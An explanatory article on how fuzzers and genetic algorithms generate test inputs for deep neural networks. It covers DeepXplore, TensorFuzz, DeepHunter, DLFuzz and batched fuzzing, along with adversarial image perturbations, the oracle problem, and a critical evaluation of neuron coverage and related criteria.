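# Fuzzing and genetic-algorithm testing of deep networks, and why it has centred on adversarial images

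## What do these tools look for, and how do fuzzing and genetic algorithms search?

Fuzzing tests software by running it on large numbers of generated inputs and recording the ones that make it fail. Researchers have applied the same idea to deep neural networks, the layered models used for image recognition, speech recognition and many other tasks. These tools, called test input generators, start from inputs that the network handles correctly, change them, keep the promising changes and report the inputs that the network gets wrong. Most of the tools work on images. Some take their search method from fuzzers for ordinary software, and others use genetic algorithms, which are optimisation methods loosely modelled on natural selection.

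In an early example, *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) tested networks based on Nvidia's DAVE-2 design, which take a frame from a camera behind a car's windscreen and output a steering angle. One network correctly steered left on a frame, but on a slightly darker copy it steered right, which would take the car into the guardrail. The test used still pictures, so the crash is inferred from the steering angle. All three variants of the design tested had scored above 99.9% accuracy on ordinary test frames. The paper defined accuracy as one minus the mean squared error of the angle, and one badly wrong angle hardly changes an average over 5,614 frames.

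### What an image classifier computes

Most of the tools target image classifiers, which are easier to describe than a driving network because the output is one label from a fixed list. The input is a list of numbers. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images, is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, so 784 numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers made up of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds the results together with a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the total. A very common activation function, ReLU, leaves positive totals alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

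total = bias + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

activation = max(0, total)

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a small network. It has two input numbers, and its first hidden layer has three neurons, with weights (4, 1), (0, −2) and (−1, 1) and no biases. For the input (0, 1), the three totals are 1, −2 and 1, so the activations are 1, 0 and 1, which pass to the next layer. The last layer produces one number per class, and the label is the class with the largest number. Many classifiers also rescale these final numbers so that they are positive and add up to one, and people read them as class probabilities, such as 0.8 for "3" and 0.15 for "5".

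Training sets a network's weights by adjusting them step by step to reduce the error on labelled examples. So no line of code contains the rule for recognising a 3, and there is no specification to check that rule against.

A classifier fails on an input when it predicts a different label from the one a competent person would give. For a steering network, the tester also has to choose a tolerance, since two good drivers would not hold the wheel at exactly the same angle. A few kinds of failure need no human judgement. In *TensorFuzz*, Odena and Goodfellow (2018) searched for inputs that make a network's arithmetic return "not a number", which is roughly equivalent to a crash.

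### How fuzzers test ordinary programs

The simplest fuzzer sends random bytes to a program. Saavedra, Rodhouse and colleagues (2019), in *A Review of Machine Learning Applications in Fuzzing*, call this a naïve fuzzer and consider it unlikely to work well, because random inputs often fail a program's first checks and never reach the deeper code where many faults are.

A toy program in the documentation for *libFuzzer*, the fuzzing library of the LLVM compiler project, shows how a fuzzer can find a bug that random inputs would rarely trigger. The program crashes if its input begins with the three characters "HI!", and it checks them one at a time. Three random bytes match with a probability of one in 256³, or about one in 17 million. But libFuzzer inserts probes into the program during compilation, so each run records which parts of the code ran (its coverage). An input that begins with "H"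 passes the first check and reaches new code. The fuzzer saves that input and mutates it further, so it then needs only the second character to pass the next check. In the documentation's sample run, the fuzzer reaches the last new piece of code at input 4,167 and then triggers the crash. Coverage is only part of the reason it succeeds, because by default libFuzzer also uses the values that the program compares to guide its mutations.

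AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), the other fuzzer that work on neural networks most often takes as its model, runs on the same principle. AFL++'s *The afl-fuzz approach*, from the documentation of a later version of the tool, sets out the loop:

1. Load the user's starting files, the seeds, into a queue.
2. Take the next file from the queue and trim it as far as possible without altering the program's measured behaviour.
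3. Mutate the file many times over.
4. Add to the queue any mutated file that made the program do something not yet on record.
5. Go back to step 2.

The mutation operators use no information about file formats. They flip bits, add or subtract small integers, overwrite values with numbers that tend to cause trouble (zero, the largest integer), and delete or duplicate blocks. AFL guides the search only by choosing which mutated files to keep. It records edges, which are transitions between pieces of code, and discards every mutated file that adds nothing to the record.

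AFL++'s *Technical Details*, an older document that the project marks as out of date, compares fuzzing with and without this feedback on GNU patch, a utility that applies edits to text files. All runs began with a dummy text file. Blind fuzzing, with a comparable number of executions, reached 265 edges. Feedback on which blocks of code had run raised this to 1,130, feedback on edges to 2,070, and AFL's full scheme, which also counts roughly how often each edge runs, to 2,597. The comparison covers only one program and one pass through the queue, and the tool's own developer made the measurements, but a nearly tenfold gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

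*Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014), a blog post by AFL's author, describes the best-known demonstration. He gave AFL a text file containing the word "hello" and used it to test a program that reads JPEG images. The program rejected the file. Changing the first byte to a particular value sent the program down a slightly different internal path, so AFL kept that version even though the program's visible behaviour stayed the same. A change to the second byte then completed a valid file header. After about six hours on an eight-core machine, AFL's queue held a real image, blank and grey, 3 pixels wide and 784 tall.

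According to the post, the method stops working when a program compares a long password with the input in one indivisible step. A nearly correct guess then takes the same path through the program as a completely wrong one, so the fuzzer has no feedback to guide it. Any search of this type needs feedback that changes before the failure appears, and for neural networks it is not obvious where that feedback should come from.

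### Why code coverage says little about a network

Odena and Goodfellow explain that running AFL on the software that implements a network is unlikely to find much. In its basic form, a network is a sequence of matrix multiplications followed by simple operations on each number. The code contains branches, but many of them depend on the size of the matrices, which the network's design fixes, and hardly at all on the values in the input. The software therefore runs mostly the same lines of code for a picture of a cat as for a picture of a lorry.

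Huang and colleagues' miniature network is an example of this. The input (0, 1) gives the activations 1, 0 and 1, and the input (1, 0) gives 4, 0 and 0. The third neuron goes from active to inactive, which may change everything downstream of it, but the computer carries out the same multiplications in the same order for both inputs.

Pei and colleagues measured what they named neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. For most of the networks they tested, a single randomly chosen input executed 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. With ten random inputs per network, code coverage was 100% for every network, while neuron coverage was at most 34%, and only 0.3% for ResNet50, a large image classifier.

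The code measured was the Python script that trains and runs each network, a thin layer on top of large numerical libraries, so 100% coverage was easy to reach. The result is good evidence that code coverage is useless as feedback here, because a measure that reaches its maximum on the first input cannot be used to rank later inputs. It is much weaker evidence for using neuron coverage instead, since neuron coverage being below its maximum does not mean that raising it will reveal faults.

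### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm maintains a population of candidate solutions and gets its feedback from a fitness function, which gives each candidate a score. In each round, or generation, it selects candidates with good scores, combines parts of two of them into a new candidate (crossover), and makes small random changes (mutation).

Suppose a tester wants an image of a 3 that a classifier mislabels. The population could be fifty copies of one correctly labelled 3, each with different faint noise. Fitness could be one minus the probability that the network assigns to "3", so a copy scores higher when that probability is lower. Selection keeps the ten best. Crossover takes the upper half of the pixels from one parent and the lower half from another, and mutation adds a little more noise to the children. The loop stops when some other digit gets the highest probability, or when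 the tester runs out of time.

Fuzzers and genetic algorithms are closely related. Saavedra and colleagues class AFL and libFuzzer as evolutionary fuzzers, which usually use coverage as the fitness function. AFL++'s developers describe it as a brute-force fuzzer combined with a very simple genetic algorithm. It also has a form of crossover, which splices two files from the queue at an arbitrary point, but only after other mutations have stopped producing anything new.

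A textbook genetic algorithm keeps the candidates that score better, whereas AFL keeps those that trigger new behaviour, adding them to the queue without automatically discarding the old ones. Testers usually need more than one failure, and a search that rewards only the score can finish with fifty near-copies of the same failing image. Pei and colleagues warn that counts of failing images mean little, because tiny changes to one image produce many more with the same root cause.

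### Adversarial examples, perturbation bounds and access

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model mislabels it but a person would still give it the original label. In the standard case, the altered image looks identical to the original. Most test input generators for images produce such inputs, whether or not the inputs are called adversarial examples.

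"Slightly" needs a definition that a program can check, and the usual one is a perturbation bound. The most common bound limits the largest change to any single pixel. If xᵢ is the original brightness of pixel i and x′ᵢ the new one, then

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i,

where ε is a small number that the tester picks. Mathematicians call the largest such difference the L-infinity norm of the change. Other norms measure the number of altered pixels (L0), the sum of all the changes (L1) or the ordinary straight-line distance (L2).

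A bound of this sort stands in for human judgement, and it can be too loose or too tight. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.5 allows every pixel of every image to move to mid-grey, which leaves no digit to recognise. A much smaller ε would rule out many harmless changes. For example, dimming a whole road scene can shift every pixel a good deal without changing how the road bends. Pei and colleagues made this complaint about testing with adversarial images, where testers must either keep to invisible changes or have people check the results.

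The search also depends on how much of the model the tester can reach. With white-box access, the tester has the weights and can read every activation. The tester can then calculate the gradient, which shows whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower a given output, and change all the pixels in the most damaging direction, as DeepXplore does. With black-box access, the tester can only submit inputs and read outputs. Genetic algorithms suit this situation because they need only a score, but that score must be graded enough to show partial progress. Class probabilities can provide this. If the model returns only the winning label, most small changes make no difference to the output and, as with the password check, the tester can't tell whether a guess is getting closer.

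### The oracle problem

An oracle is whatever decides whether an output is wrong. Fuzzers for ordinary programs get one with almost no extra work, since a crash, a hang or runaway memory use is a fault whatever the input was. A classifier that reads a 3 as an 8 returns "8" without any of these symptoms. To call that an error, the tester must know that the image shows a 3, but a newly generated image has no label. Having people label the images defeats the purpose of automation, and in some fields labelling is hard even for experts. Pei and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where a security professional will struggle to classify a program without running it.

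Tools that test image classifiers usually assume that a mutated image keeps its seed's label. If the seed was a 3 and the change was small, the new image is assumed to be a 3 too. These tools limit the size of the perturbation mainly to make this assumption plausible. Odena and Goodfellow, for example, offer a version of their image mutation with an L-infinity limit, ε, so that the result plausibly stays in the seed's class. The assumption takes no extra work to apply, but its reliability depends on how well ε is chosen.

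A more general answer is a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the output should behave when the input changes in a known way. A tester who doesn't know the right steering angle for a road scene can still check that a little blur leaves the angle roughly the same. Odena and Goodfellow cite work by Tian and colleagues that tests driving networks this way, with blurring and shearing among the transformations. The expected output can also change. If the tester mirrors the scene, a left turn should become a right turn. Keeping the seed's label is the simplest metamorphic relation. The drawback is that a person has to think of each relation, decide how much deviation to tolerate, and be right that it holds for every seed. The blur relation, for example, no longer holds when the image is so blurred that no driver could follow the road.

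DeepXplore compares models, which software engineers call differential testing. Pei and colleagues ran three networks for each task and looked for inputs on which one disagreed with the others. This method requires no labels and no limit on visible change, so a darkened road scene can count as a test. However, there must be at least two models for the same task, and they must differ enough for the search to find disagreements. When the researchers compared a small digit classifier with a copy whose training data differed by one image out of 60,000, the search found no disagreement within 1,000 steps.

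Disagreement also doesn't show which model is wrong. When Pei and colleagues need a label, they use the majority's, assuming the majority is more likely to be right. The method cannot detect a mistake that all the models make. Pei and colleagues consider such shared mistakes unlikely because most networks are built and trained independently, but they do not measure how often they happen. Their own networks give some reason to doubt this assumption, since the three digit classifiers were trained on the same 60,000 images, and any gap in those images would affect all three.

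## How does a fuzzer find images that a network gets wrong?

A fuzzer for image classifiers runs much the same loop as AFL, with images in the queue instead of files. Two parts of AFL need replacing: the crash that signals a failure, and the record of edges that determines which mutants to keep. In outline, the loop looks like this:

```
queue    = images the network labels correctly
failures = empty list

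repeat until time runs out:
    parent  = choose an image from the queue
    mutants = several changed copies of parent
    discard mutants that break the limit on changes
    run the network on the remaining mutants as one batch
    for each mutant:
        if its label differs from the original seed's label:
            add it to failures
        else if its activations are new:
            add it to the queue
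```

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a classifier scores each image as a "3" and as an "8", then picks the label with the higher score. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the fuzzer may not change any pixel by more than 0.10 from its value in the original seed. The fuzzer treats a mutant as new if its pair of scores is more than 1.0 away, in straight-line distance, from every stored pair. The queue starts with one image of a 3, which scores 5.0 for "3" and 1.0 for "8".

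| Round | Mutant | Parent | Largest pixel change from seed | Scores for "3" and "8" | Distance to nearest stored pair | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | seed | 0.14 | not run | none | discard, over the limit |
| 1 | B | seed | 0.06 | 4.8 and 1.3 | 0.36 | discard, nothing new |
| 1 | C | seed | 0.08 | 3.9 and 2.2 | 1.63 | add to queue |
| 2 | D | C | 0.07 | 4.2 and 2.0 | 0.36 | discard, nothing new |
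| 2 | E | C | 0.09 | 3.0 and 3.4 | not needed | record as failure |

The network still classified mutant C correctly, so a tester interested only in failures would have discarded it. Because the fuzzer kept it, the second round began from an image on which "3" led by 1.7 points instead of 4.0. This was partly luck, because change in any direction counts under the rule. A mutant with scores of 6.2 and 0.3 would also have joined the queue, although it is further from a failure than the seed.

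### Which image to mutate next

TensorFuzz favours recent arrivals. If image cₖ joined the queue at time tₖ, the probability of choosing it at time t is

p(cₖ, t) = e^(tₖ − t) / Σⱼ e^(tⱼ − t)

where the sum runs over every image in the queue. Each extra unit of age makes an image about 2.7 times less likely to be chosen. For three images that joined at times 1, 2 and 3, the probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67%. Odena and Goodfellow reasoned that a recent image is more likely to lead to new coverage, and that this advantage fades. They found that choosing uniformly at random worked acceptably too, but more slowly.

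*DeepHunter*, by Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018), instead favours images that the fuzzer has seldom used. Its queue holds batches of images, and the probability of selecting batch B depends on f(B), the number of times the tool has already fuzzed it:

P(B) = 1 − f(B)/γ, until this falls to a minimum p_min

For example, with γ set to 20 and p_min to 0.1, a new batch has a selection probability of 1, a batch used ten times has 0.5, and a batch used 18 times or more stays at 0.1, so the fuzzer can still select it.

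The selection rule made a large difference in at least one test. Xie, Chen and colleagues, in *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*, compared rules on LeNet-4, a small digit classifier, starting from 500 correctly classified images and running each rule for 2,000 iterations. DeepHunter's rule found 2,096 errors and uniform choice found 2,030. TensorFuzz's rule found 680, and a similar recency rule from DeepTest, the driving-network tool by Tian and colleagues, found 677. Random testing without coverage guidance found 390.

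This result doesn't necessarily contradict Odena and Goodfellow's preference for recent images, because they were mostly looking for other kinds of failure. A rule that favours recent images also keeps returning to the latest descendants of a few seeds, and these may already have been changed almost as much as the fuzzer allows. The experiment ran the rival rules inside DeepHunter, so it compares the rules, not the complete tools. It gives good reason to avoid a strong bias towards recent images, but little reason to prefer DeepHunter's formula to uniform random choice, which the formula beat by only 3% on one network.

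### Changing an image while keeping its label

TensorFuzz mutates images by adding random noise and clipping any pixel value that falls outside the range used in training. DeepHunter has eight transformations. Four change pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise), and four are affine, which means they move the pixels (translation, scaling, shearing and rotation).

A pixel-by-pixel limit works badly for affine changes such as rotation. Rotating a digit by a few degrees turns some black pixels white and some white ones black, but a person still sees the same digit. Xie, Ma and colleagues therefore restrict the settings of each affine change to keep it small, and assume that it preserves the label. They allow only one affine change in an image's history, because several in a row tend to produce meaningless pictures. After that change, the tool measures further changes against the transformed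 image instead of the original.

For those further changes, a mutation that alters fewer than a fraction α of the pixels may change each of them by any amount. Otherwise, every change must stay below a fraction β of the full brightness range of 255. If α is 0.02 and β is 0.2, for example, a mutant of a 784-pixel digit may have up to 15 pixels that differ by any amount, or any number that differ by less than 51 levels. If a mutant breaks these limits, the tool tries another transformation, up to a fixed number of attempts.

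DeepHunter also makes more mutants from images that have more room left to change. It estimates that room as

β × 255 × (number of pixels) − (total change so far)

With the same β, an unmodified digit has room for 39,984 brightness levels of change. A digit that has already changed by 30,000 levels has about a quarter of that room left, so the tool spends fewer attempts on it. Neither the rule nor the estimate depends on what the picture shows. They make it likely that the label stays correct, but cannot guarantee it.

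### Following the gradient

Random mutation wastes many attempts, because most directions lead nowhere near a failure. DeepXplore has white-box access to its networks, so it can calculate a useful direction. It starts from an image that all the networks label c, picks one network j at random, and changes the image x to increase

Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ fₙ(x)

Here Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to label c, and fₙ(x) is the output of a neuron n that no test has yet activated. The first term keeps the other networks on the original label, and the second pushes network j away from it. The third favours inputs that activate neuron n, so that the failures found are more varied. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the three terms.

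Suppose three networks each give "car" a probability of 0.9. With λ₁ at 1 and the neuron term left out, the objective is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. If changes to the image lower the first two networks' probabilities to 0.85 and the third's to 0.3, the objective rises to 1.4, and the third network has probably switched to another label.

At each step, the tool calculates the gradient of the whole objective, adjusts it to satisfy any constraints, and adds a multiple of it to the image. It repeats this until the networks disagree, then saves the image and moves on to the next seed. The constraints control how the image changes. Under the lighting constraint, every pixel must change by the same amount, and the average gradient determines whether the image gets brighter or darker. Other constraints allow changes only inside one rectangle, to imitate something blocking the camera, or add small black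 patches, to imitate dirt on the lens.

Pei and colleagues report finding an average of about one failing input per second across all their image and malware models, on a laptop with a graphics card. Using only lighting changes and 2,000 seeds per network, they found 1,969 to 1,996 disagreements for three large classifiers of ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), 1,720 to 1,930 for the steering networks, and 827 to 1,968 for the digit classifiers. The speed depends on settings such as the step size. For the ImageNet classifiers, the first failure took an average of 1.06 seconds with a step size of 10 and 9.3 seconds with a step size of 0.01. The speed also depends on how much the networks differ. Making two digit classifiers disagree took an average of 257 steps when their training sets differed by 10,000 images out of 60,000, and 616 steps when the sets differed by 100.

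DLFuzz removes the need for several networks. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, compare one network's label for the mutated image with its own label for the original. If the two labels differ and the change is too small to see, at least one of them must be wrong, so no person has to supply the correct answer. In simplified form, the objective is

(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄) − c + λ(n₁ + … + n₁₀)

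where c is the network's confidence in the original label, c₁ to c₄ are its confidences in the next four labels, and n₁ to n₁₀ are the outputs of ten neurons that the tool wants to activate. The gradient of this objective supplies the mutation. DLFuzz then works like a fuzzer, keeping mutants that raise neuron coverage by enough and stay very close to the original.

Guo and colleagues tested DLFuzz on the six digit and ImageNet classifiers that DeepXplore had used, with 20 images for each. On average, DLFuzz generated 339% more failing images than DeepXplore, changed the images 90% less, and took 20% less time per failure. It was slower on ResNet50, taking 16.7 seconds per failure against DeepXplore's 10.5, because choosing among about 94,000 neurons was slow.

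These averages exaggerate DLFuzz's advantage. DeepXplore leaves a seed as soon as it finds one failure, while DLFuzz can collect several from the same seed, so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean more distinct faults. DeepXplore's lighting changes are meant to be visible, so DLFuzz's smaller perturbations reflect a difference in purpose as much as in quality. DLFuzz's more lasting contribution is its check for failure, which needs only one model.

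### Recognising something new

Networks produce continuous numbers, so almost every new image yields activations that TensorFuzz has not recorded exactly. If it kept every such image, its queue would fill up with trivial variations. It therefore finds the stored activation vector nearest to the new one and keeps the image only if the distance between them exceeds a threshold, L. A small L lets near-copies into the queue, and a very large L keeps almost everything out. TensorFuzz saves time by using an approximate nearest-neighbour search. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results by storing only the final scores or the activations of the layer before them.

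DeepHunter offers six coverage criteria based on individual neurons. It divides each neuron's range of values into intervals and ignores a mutant if it only produces values in intervals that earlier images have reached. AFL similarly groups its counts of repeated edges.

The search can stall when mutants stop adding coverage, as one of DeepHunter's runs shows. The 2018 experiments gave each combination of network and criterion 24 hours, and nearly all produced hundreds or thousands of failing images. ResNet-20, a classifier of small colour photographs, produced none when neuron coverage guided the search. After 24 batches, no mutant added any coverage, so none joined the queue, and every new image was only one mutation away from an existing one. Xie and colleagues explain that one of their cautious mutations rarely causes an error on its own. The search has to build up several small changes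 by mutating queued images again, and it can only do that while new mutants still increase coverage.

TensorFuzz and DeepHunter mutate images at random and check the coverage afterwards. *DeepSmartFuzzer* (Demir, Eniser and Sen, 2019) instead plans whole sequences of mutations with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that many game-playing programs use. It treats fuzzing as a two-player game in which the first player picks a region of the image and the second picks a change to make there, such as altering the brightness or adding blur. The game ends when the image has moved too far from the original, and the reward is the increase in coverage.

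The search builds a tree of possible moves by repeating four steps:

1. Follow the most promising moves from the top of the tree to its edge.
2. Add a new move there.
3. Complete the sequence with random moves.
4. Pass the reward back to every move on the path.

A move is promising if it has done well or if the search has rarely tried it. Its score is

v + e × √(ln N / n)

where v is the value of the move so far, n is the number of visits to it, N is the number of visits to its parent, and e controls how much the search explores. For illustration, take N as 11 and e as 0.1. A move with a value of 0.20 and ten visits scores 0.249, while a move with a value of 0.10 and one visit scores 0.255, so the search tries the second one next.

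Demir and colleagues report higher coverage than earlier fuzzers achieved, and they found that some of the resulting images were adversarial examples. Their tree search raises whichever coverage criterion the tester has chosen more effectively, but its reward does not take wrong labels into account, so it finds more faults only if that criterion is related to faults.

### Errors that the test set missed

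Odena and Goodfellow's two image experiments compare coverage guidance with random search. In the first, they trained a digit classifier using a deliberately poorly written formula for its training error, which could return "not a number". The classifier reached 98% accuracy on validation images, and no image in MNIST triggered the fault. TensorFuzz found a failing image in each of its ten runs. Random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each.

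This is strong evidence that coverage guidance helps find this particular fault. A gradient would not obviously help, since there is no natural measure of how close an ordinary output is to "not a number". The researchers planted the fault themselves, but similar ones exist in practice. In the 2019 version of the paper, Odena, Goodfellow and two co-authors report using the tool to find broken loss functions (formulas for training error) in popular GitHub repositories.

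The second experiment tested quantization, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits so that it needs less computing power to run, for instance on a phone. Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier with 32-bit numbers and cut all its weights and activations to 16 bits. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images. TensorFuzz could change each pixel by up to 0.4, and for 70% of the seed images it tried, it found an altered image on which the two versions disagreed. Random search with the same number of mutations found no new disagreements.

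The experiment shows that the two versions can agree on a test set yet disagree on nearby images, but it gives less evidence of how much harm the rounding did. Rounding usually shifts the scores only slightly, so the versions are most likely to disagree where two labels are almost tied. The disagreements that TensorFuzz found near most seeds were probably such cases, and the 32-bit version is unreliable there too. The bound also allows large changes. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual for MNIST, a black background may rise to 0.4 while a white stroke falls to 0.6. Odena and Goodfellow state that nearly all images within the bound still have a clear label, but they give no measurements to support this.

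Xie, Ma and colleagues ran a similar test with DeepHunter, rounding 1%, 50% or all of a network's weights to 16 bits. In every case, the generated images exposed disagreements between the original and rounded networks, although the original seeds had exposed none. Rounding all the weights sometimes produced fewer disagreements than rounding only some, so the number of disagreements is a poor measure of the damage from rounding. The conference paper *DeepHunter* (2019) reports that the tool found four times as many quantization defects as TensorFuzz on MobileNet, a compact image classifier.

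### Testing many images at once

Graphics processors can run a network on a hundred images in little more time than on one. TensorFuzz and DeepHunter already ran the network on batches of images, but TensorFuzz still did its mutations and coverage checks outside the graphics processor. In *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (June 2026), Zhang and Sui carry out the whole fuzzing loop as operations on batches.

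Their fuzzer starts from specifications instead of bare images. Each specification has two parts: the lowest and highest value allowed for every pixel, and a property that the output must satisfy. In the experiments, the property is that the correct label c* keeps the highest score:

f(x)[c*] − f(x)[c] > 0 for every other label c

Zhang and Sui build both parts into the network as extra layers with no trainable parameters. The first layer moves any out-of-range pixel to the nearest permitted value, and the last checks whether the property holds. A single pass through the extended network therefore does both for every image in the batch. The last layer could also check other properties, such as a minimum margin between two scores.

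In each round, the fuzzer applies one type of mutation to the whole batch: a gradient step with probability 0.5, random noise with probability 0.3, or a push towards the edge of the permitted range with probability 0.2. The size of the change can be proportional to the width of each pixel's range. If a pixel may vary by 0.2 and the scale factor is 0.1, its step is 0.02. Mutants that add coverage or violate the property go back into the queue with an energy score, and the fuzzer chooses images with probability proportional to that score. A mutant gets 10 points for new coverage and 100 for a violation.

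The tests used six small convolutional networks, the standard type for images. Three recognise traffic signs, two classify images from CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and one classifies images from TinyImageNet. The largest has 3.8 million weights. The batched fuzzer had one minute per network, while the comparison program, which handled one image at a time, had one minute per specification, or more than three hours for TinyImageNet's 199 specifications. The table shows the results for the version that adapts the step to each pixel.

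| Test set | Images per second, one at a time | Images per second, batched | Violations, one at a time | Violations, batched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 79.6 | 417.9 | 19,229 | 75,208 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.2 | 524.0 | 14,562 | 61,527 |
| TinyImageNet | 10.9 | 430.7 | 16,890 | 25,274 |

Batching increased speed 5-fold on traffic signs, 34-fold on CIFAR-100 and 40-fold on TinyImageNet. The number of violations rose about fourfold on traffic signs and CIFAR-100, and by half on TinyImageNet. Adapting the step to each pixel made little difference at the default setting, though it helped on TinyImageNet when the scale factor was very small.

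The speed-up over earlier tools is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Zhang and Sui wrote their own program to stand in for DeepHunter, and it runs the network on one image at a time, while DeepHunter is designed to run it on batches. They say DeepHunter has no official open-source version, although Xie, Chen and colleagues gave an address for the source code when they described the tool. Zhang and Sui did not test TensorFuzz, partly because nobody has maintained its code since 2019.

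The violation counts need even more caution. On traffic signs, three networks running for a minute each at 417.9 images per second would generate about 75,200 images, and the reported number of violations is 75,208, so nearly every mutant must have failed. This is expected, because the queue gives violations 100 points and then mutates them again, and a small change to a failing image usually leaves it failing. The violations come from about 45 starting images, or more than 1,600 for each, so most of them are probably variations on a few failures. Speed also can't fully explain the gap between the programs. By the same arithmetic, the one-at-a-time program generated roughly 200,000 traffic-sign images in its longer total time, yet far fewer of them failed. It also used a fixed step size, so batching isn't the only difference between the programs.

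## Does covering more of the network's internal states find more faults?

A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps a correctly classified mutant only if it adds coverage, so the guidance is useful only if new coverage tends to lead towards failures. There is reason to expect this for ordinary programs, because a test can't expose a bug in code it never runs. This reasoning doesn't carry over to neural networks, because a neuron below the activation threshold can still affect the prediction, as Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) point out in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*. Only experiments can settle whether guidance by coverage helps find faults in networks, and the answer may depend on how the tester defines coverage.

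### Criteria that count neurons

Let out(n, x) be the activation of neuron n on input x. For a set of test inputs T, neuron coverage with threshold t is

NC = (number of neurons with out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T) / (number of neurons)

Testers usually rescale the activations in each layer to run from 0 to 1 before applying the threshold.

This criterion ignores how far above the threshold a neuron goes. Ma and colleagues proposed finer criteria in DeepGauge (2018), which *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) sets out. The tester first runs the training data through the network and records the lowest and highest activation of each neuron, lowₙ and highₙ. K-multisection neuron coverage divides each of these ranges into k equal sections:

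KMNC = (number of sections that at least one test reaches) / (k × number of neurons)

Neuron boundary coverage looks outside the ranges instead:

NBC = (neurons pushed above highₙ + neurons pushed below lowₙ) / (2 × number of neurons)

A variant, strong neuron activation coverage, counts only the neurons pushed above highₙ and divides by the number of neurons.

For example, suppose a network has four neurons, A to D, and each one's activation ranged from 0 to 4 in training. The threshold is 1, and each neuron's range is divided into four sections of width 1, for 16 sections in total. The rescaling is left out here.

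| Input | A | B | C | D | Neuron coverage so far | 4-section coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 3.2 | 2/4 = 50% | 4/16 = 25% |
| x₂ | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0 | 3.6 | 2/4 = 50% | 5/16 = 31% |
| x₃ | 2.2 | 0.4 | 4.6 | 1.1 | 4/4 = 100% | 8/16 = 50% |

The input x₂ activates the same two neurons as x₁, so a fuzzer guided by neuron coverage would discard it. Under the finer criterion it counts as new, because B's value now falls in the section from 1 to 2. After x₃, neuron coverage is at its maximum and can't guide the search further, although half the sections are still empty. C's value of 4.6 lies above its training range, so it fills no section, but it raises neuron boundary coverage from zero to 1/8.

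In *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Sun, Huang and Kroening proposed coverage criteria for pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. Their sign-sign coverage counts a pair as covered if both neurons change sign between two test inputs while every other neuron in the earlier layer keeps its sign. This isolates the earlier neuron's influence on the later one. Odena and Goodfellow decided against using these criteria in TensorFuzz, partly because convolutional networks would need special modifications.

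### Criteria that measure distance and spread

Surprise coverage compares a test with the training data. It uses the vector of activations in one chosen layer, a(x), and measures how unusual that vector is. Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026), in *FuzzInsight*, use three versions. The likelihood-based version estimates how densely the training vectors lie around a(x):

density(x) = average of K(a(x) − a(xᵢ)) over the training inputs xᵢ

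surprise(x) = −log density(x)

K is a bell-shaped function that is largest when the two vectors are equal, so a test input far from all the training data has low density and high surprise.

The distance-based version divides one distance by another:

surprise(x) = d₁ / d₂

The tester finds the training input nearest to x among those with the label that the network gives x. The distance to it is d₁, and d₂ is the distance from that training input to the nearest one with a different label. If d₁ is 3 and d₂ is 4, the surprise is 0.75. The third version uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a(x) lies from the average vector μ of its predicted class and counts a deviation for more in directions where the training data vary little:

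surprise(x) = (a(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a(x) − μ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training vectors.

To turn these scores into coverage, the tester picks an upper limit U, divides the range from 0 to U into k equal buckets, and calculates the share of buckets that contain at least one test. If U is 2 and there are four buckets, tests with surprise scores of 0.6, 0.75 and 1.7 fall into two of them, so coverage is 50%. High coverage therefore requires tests at many levels of surprise, including low ones.

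Yuan and colleagues object to all criteria that treat neurons one at a time or sort values into bins. Neurons in a layer tend to rise and fall together, and images of a single class can be enough to saturate neuron coverage. Their alternative, neural coverage (NLC), measures how widely a layer's activations spread and how strongly they vary together. For a layer of m neurons,

NLC of the layer = (sum of |cov(i, j)| over all pairs i, j) / m²

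where cov(i, j) is the covariance of neurons i and j, and cov(i, i) is the variance of neuron i. The value for the network is the sum over its layers. NLC needs no threshold or number of sections.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that this measure doesn't qualify as coverage, because adding tests can lower it. Suppose two tests give a neuron the activations +10 and −10, a variance of 100. Adding tests at +5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring tests that would lower the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. The final value is 62.5 if the tests at +5 and −5 come first and 100 if they come last.

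Kim and colleagues shuffled ordinary test sets 20 times and found that the highest and lowest NLC differed by 0.84% to 4.22% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and by 7.46% to 10.42% on ImageNet. These gaps are much smaller than in the four-test example, but they could still reverse the ranking of two similar test sets. Although NLC is intended to cover all the layers, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every network they tested. Two of the critics, Kim and Yoo, had helped to devise a rival criterion, surprise coverage, but anyone can check the arithmetic of their objection.

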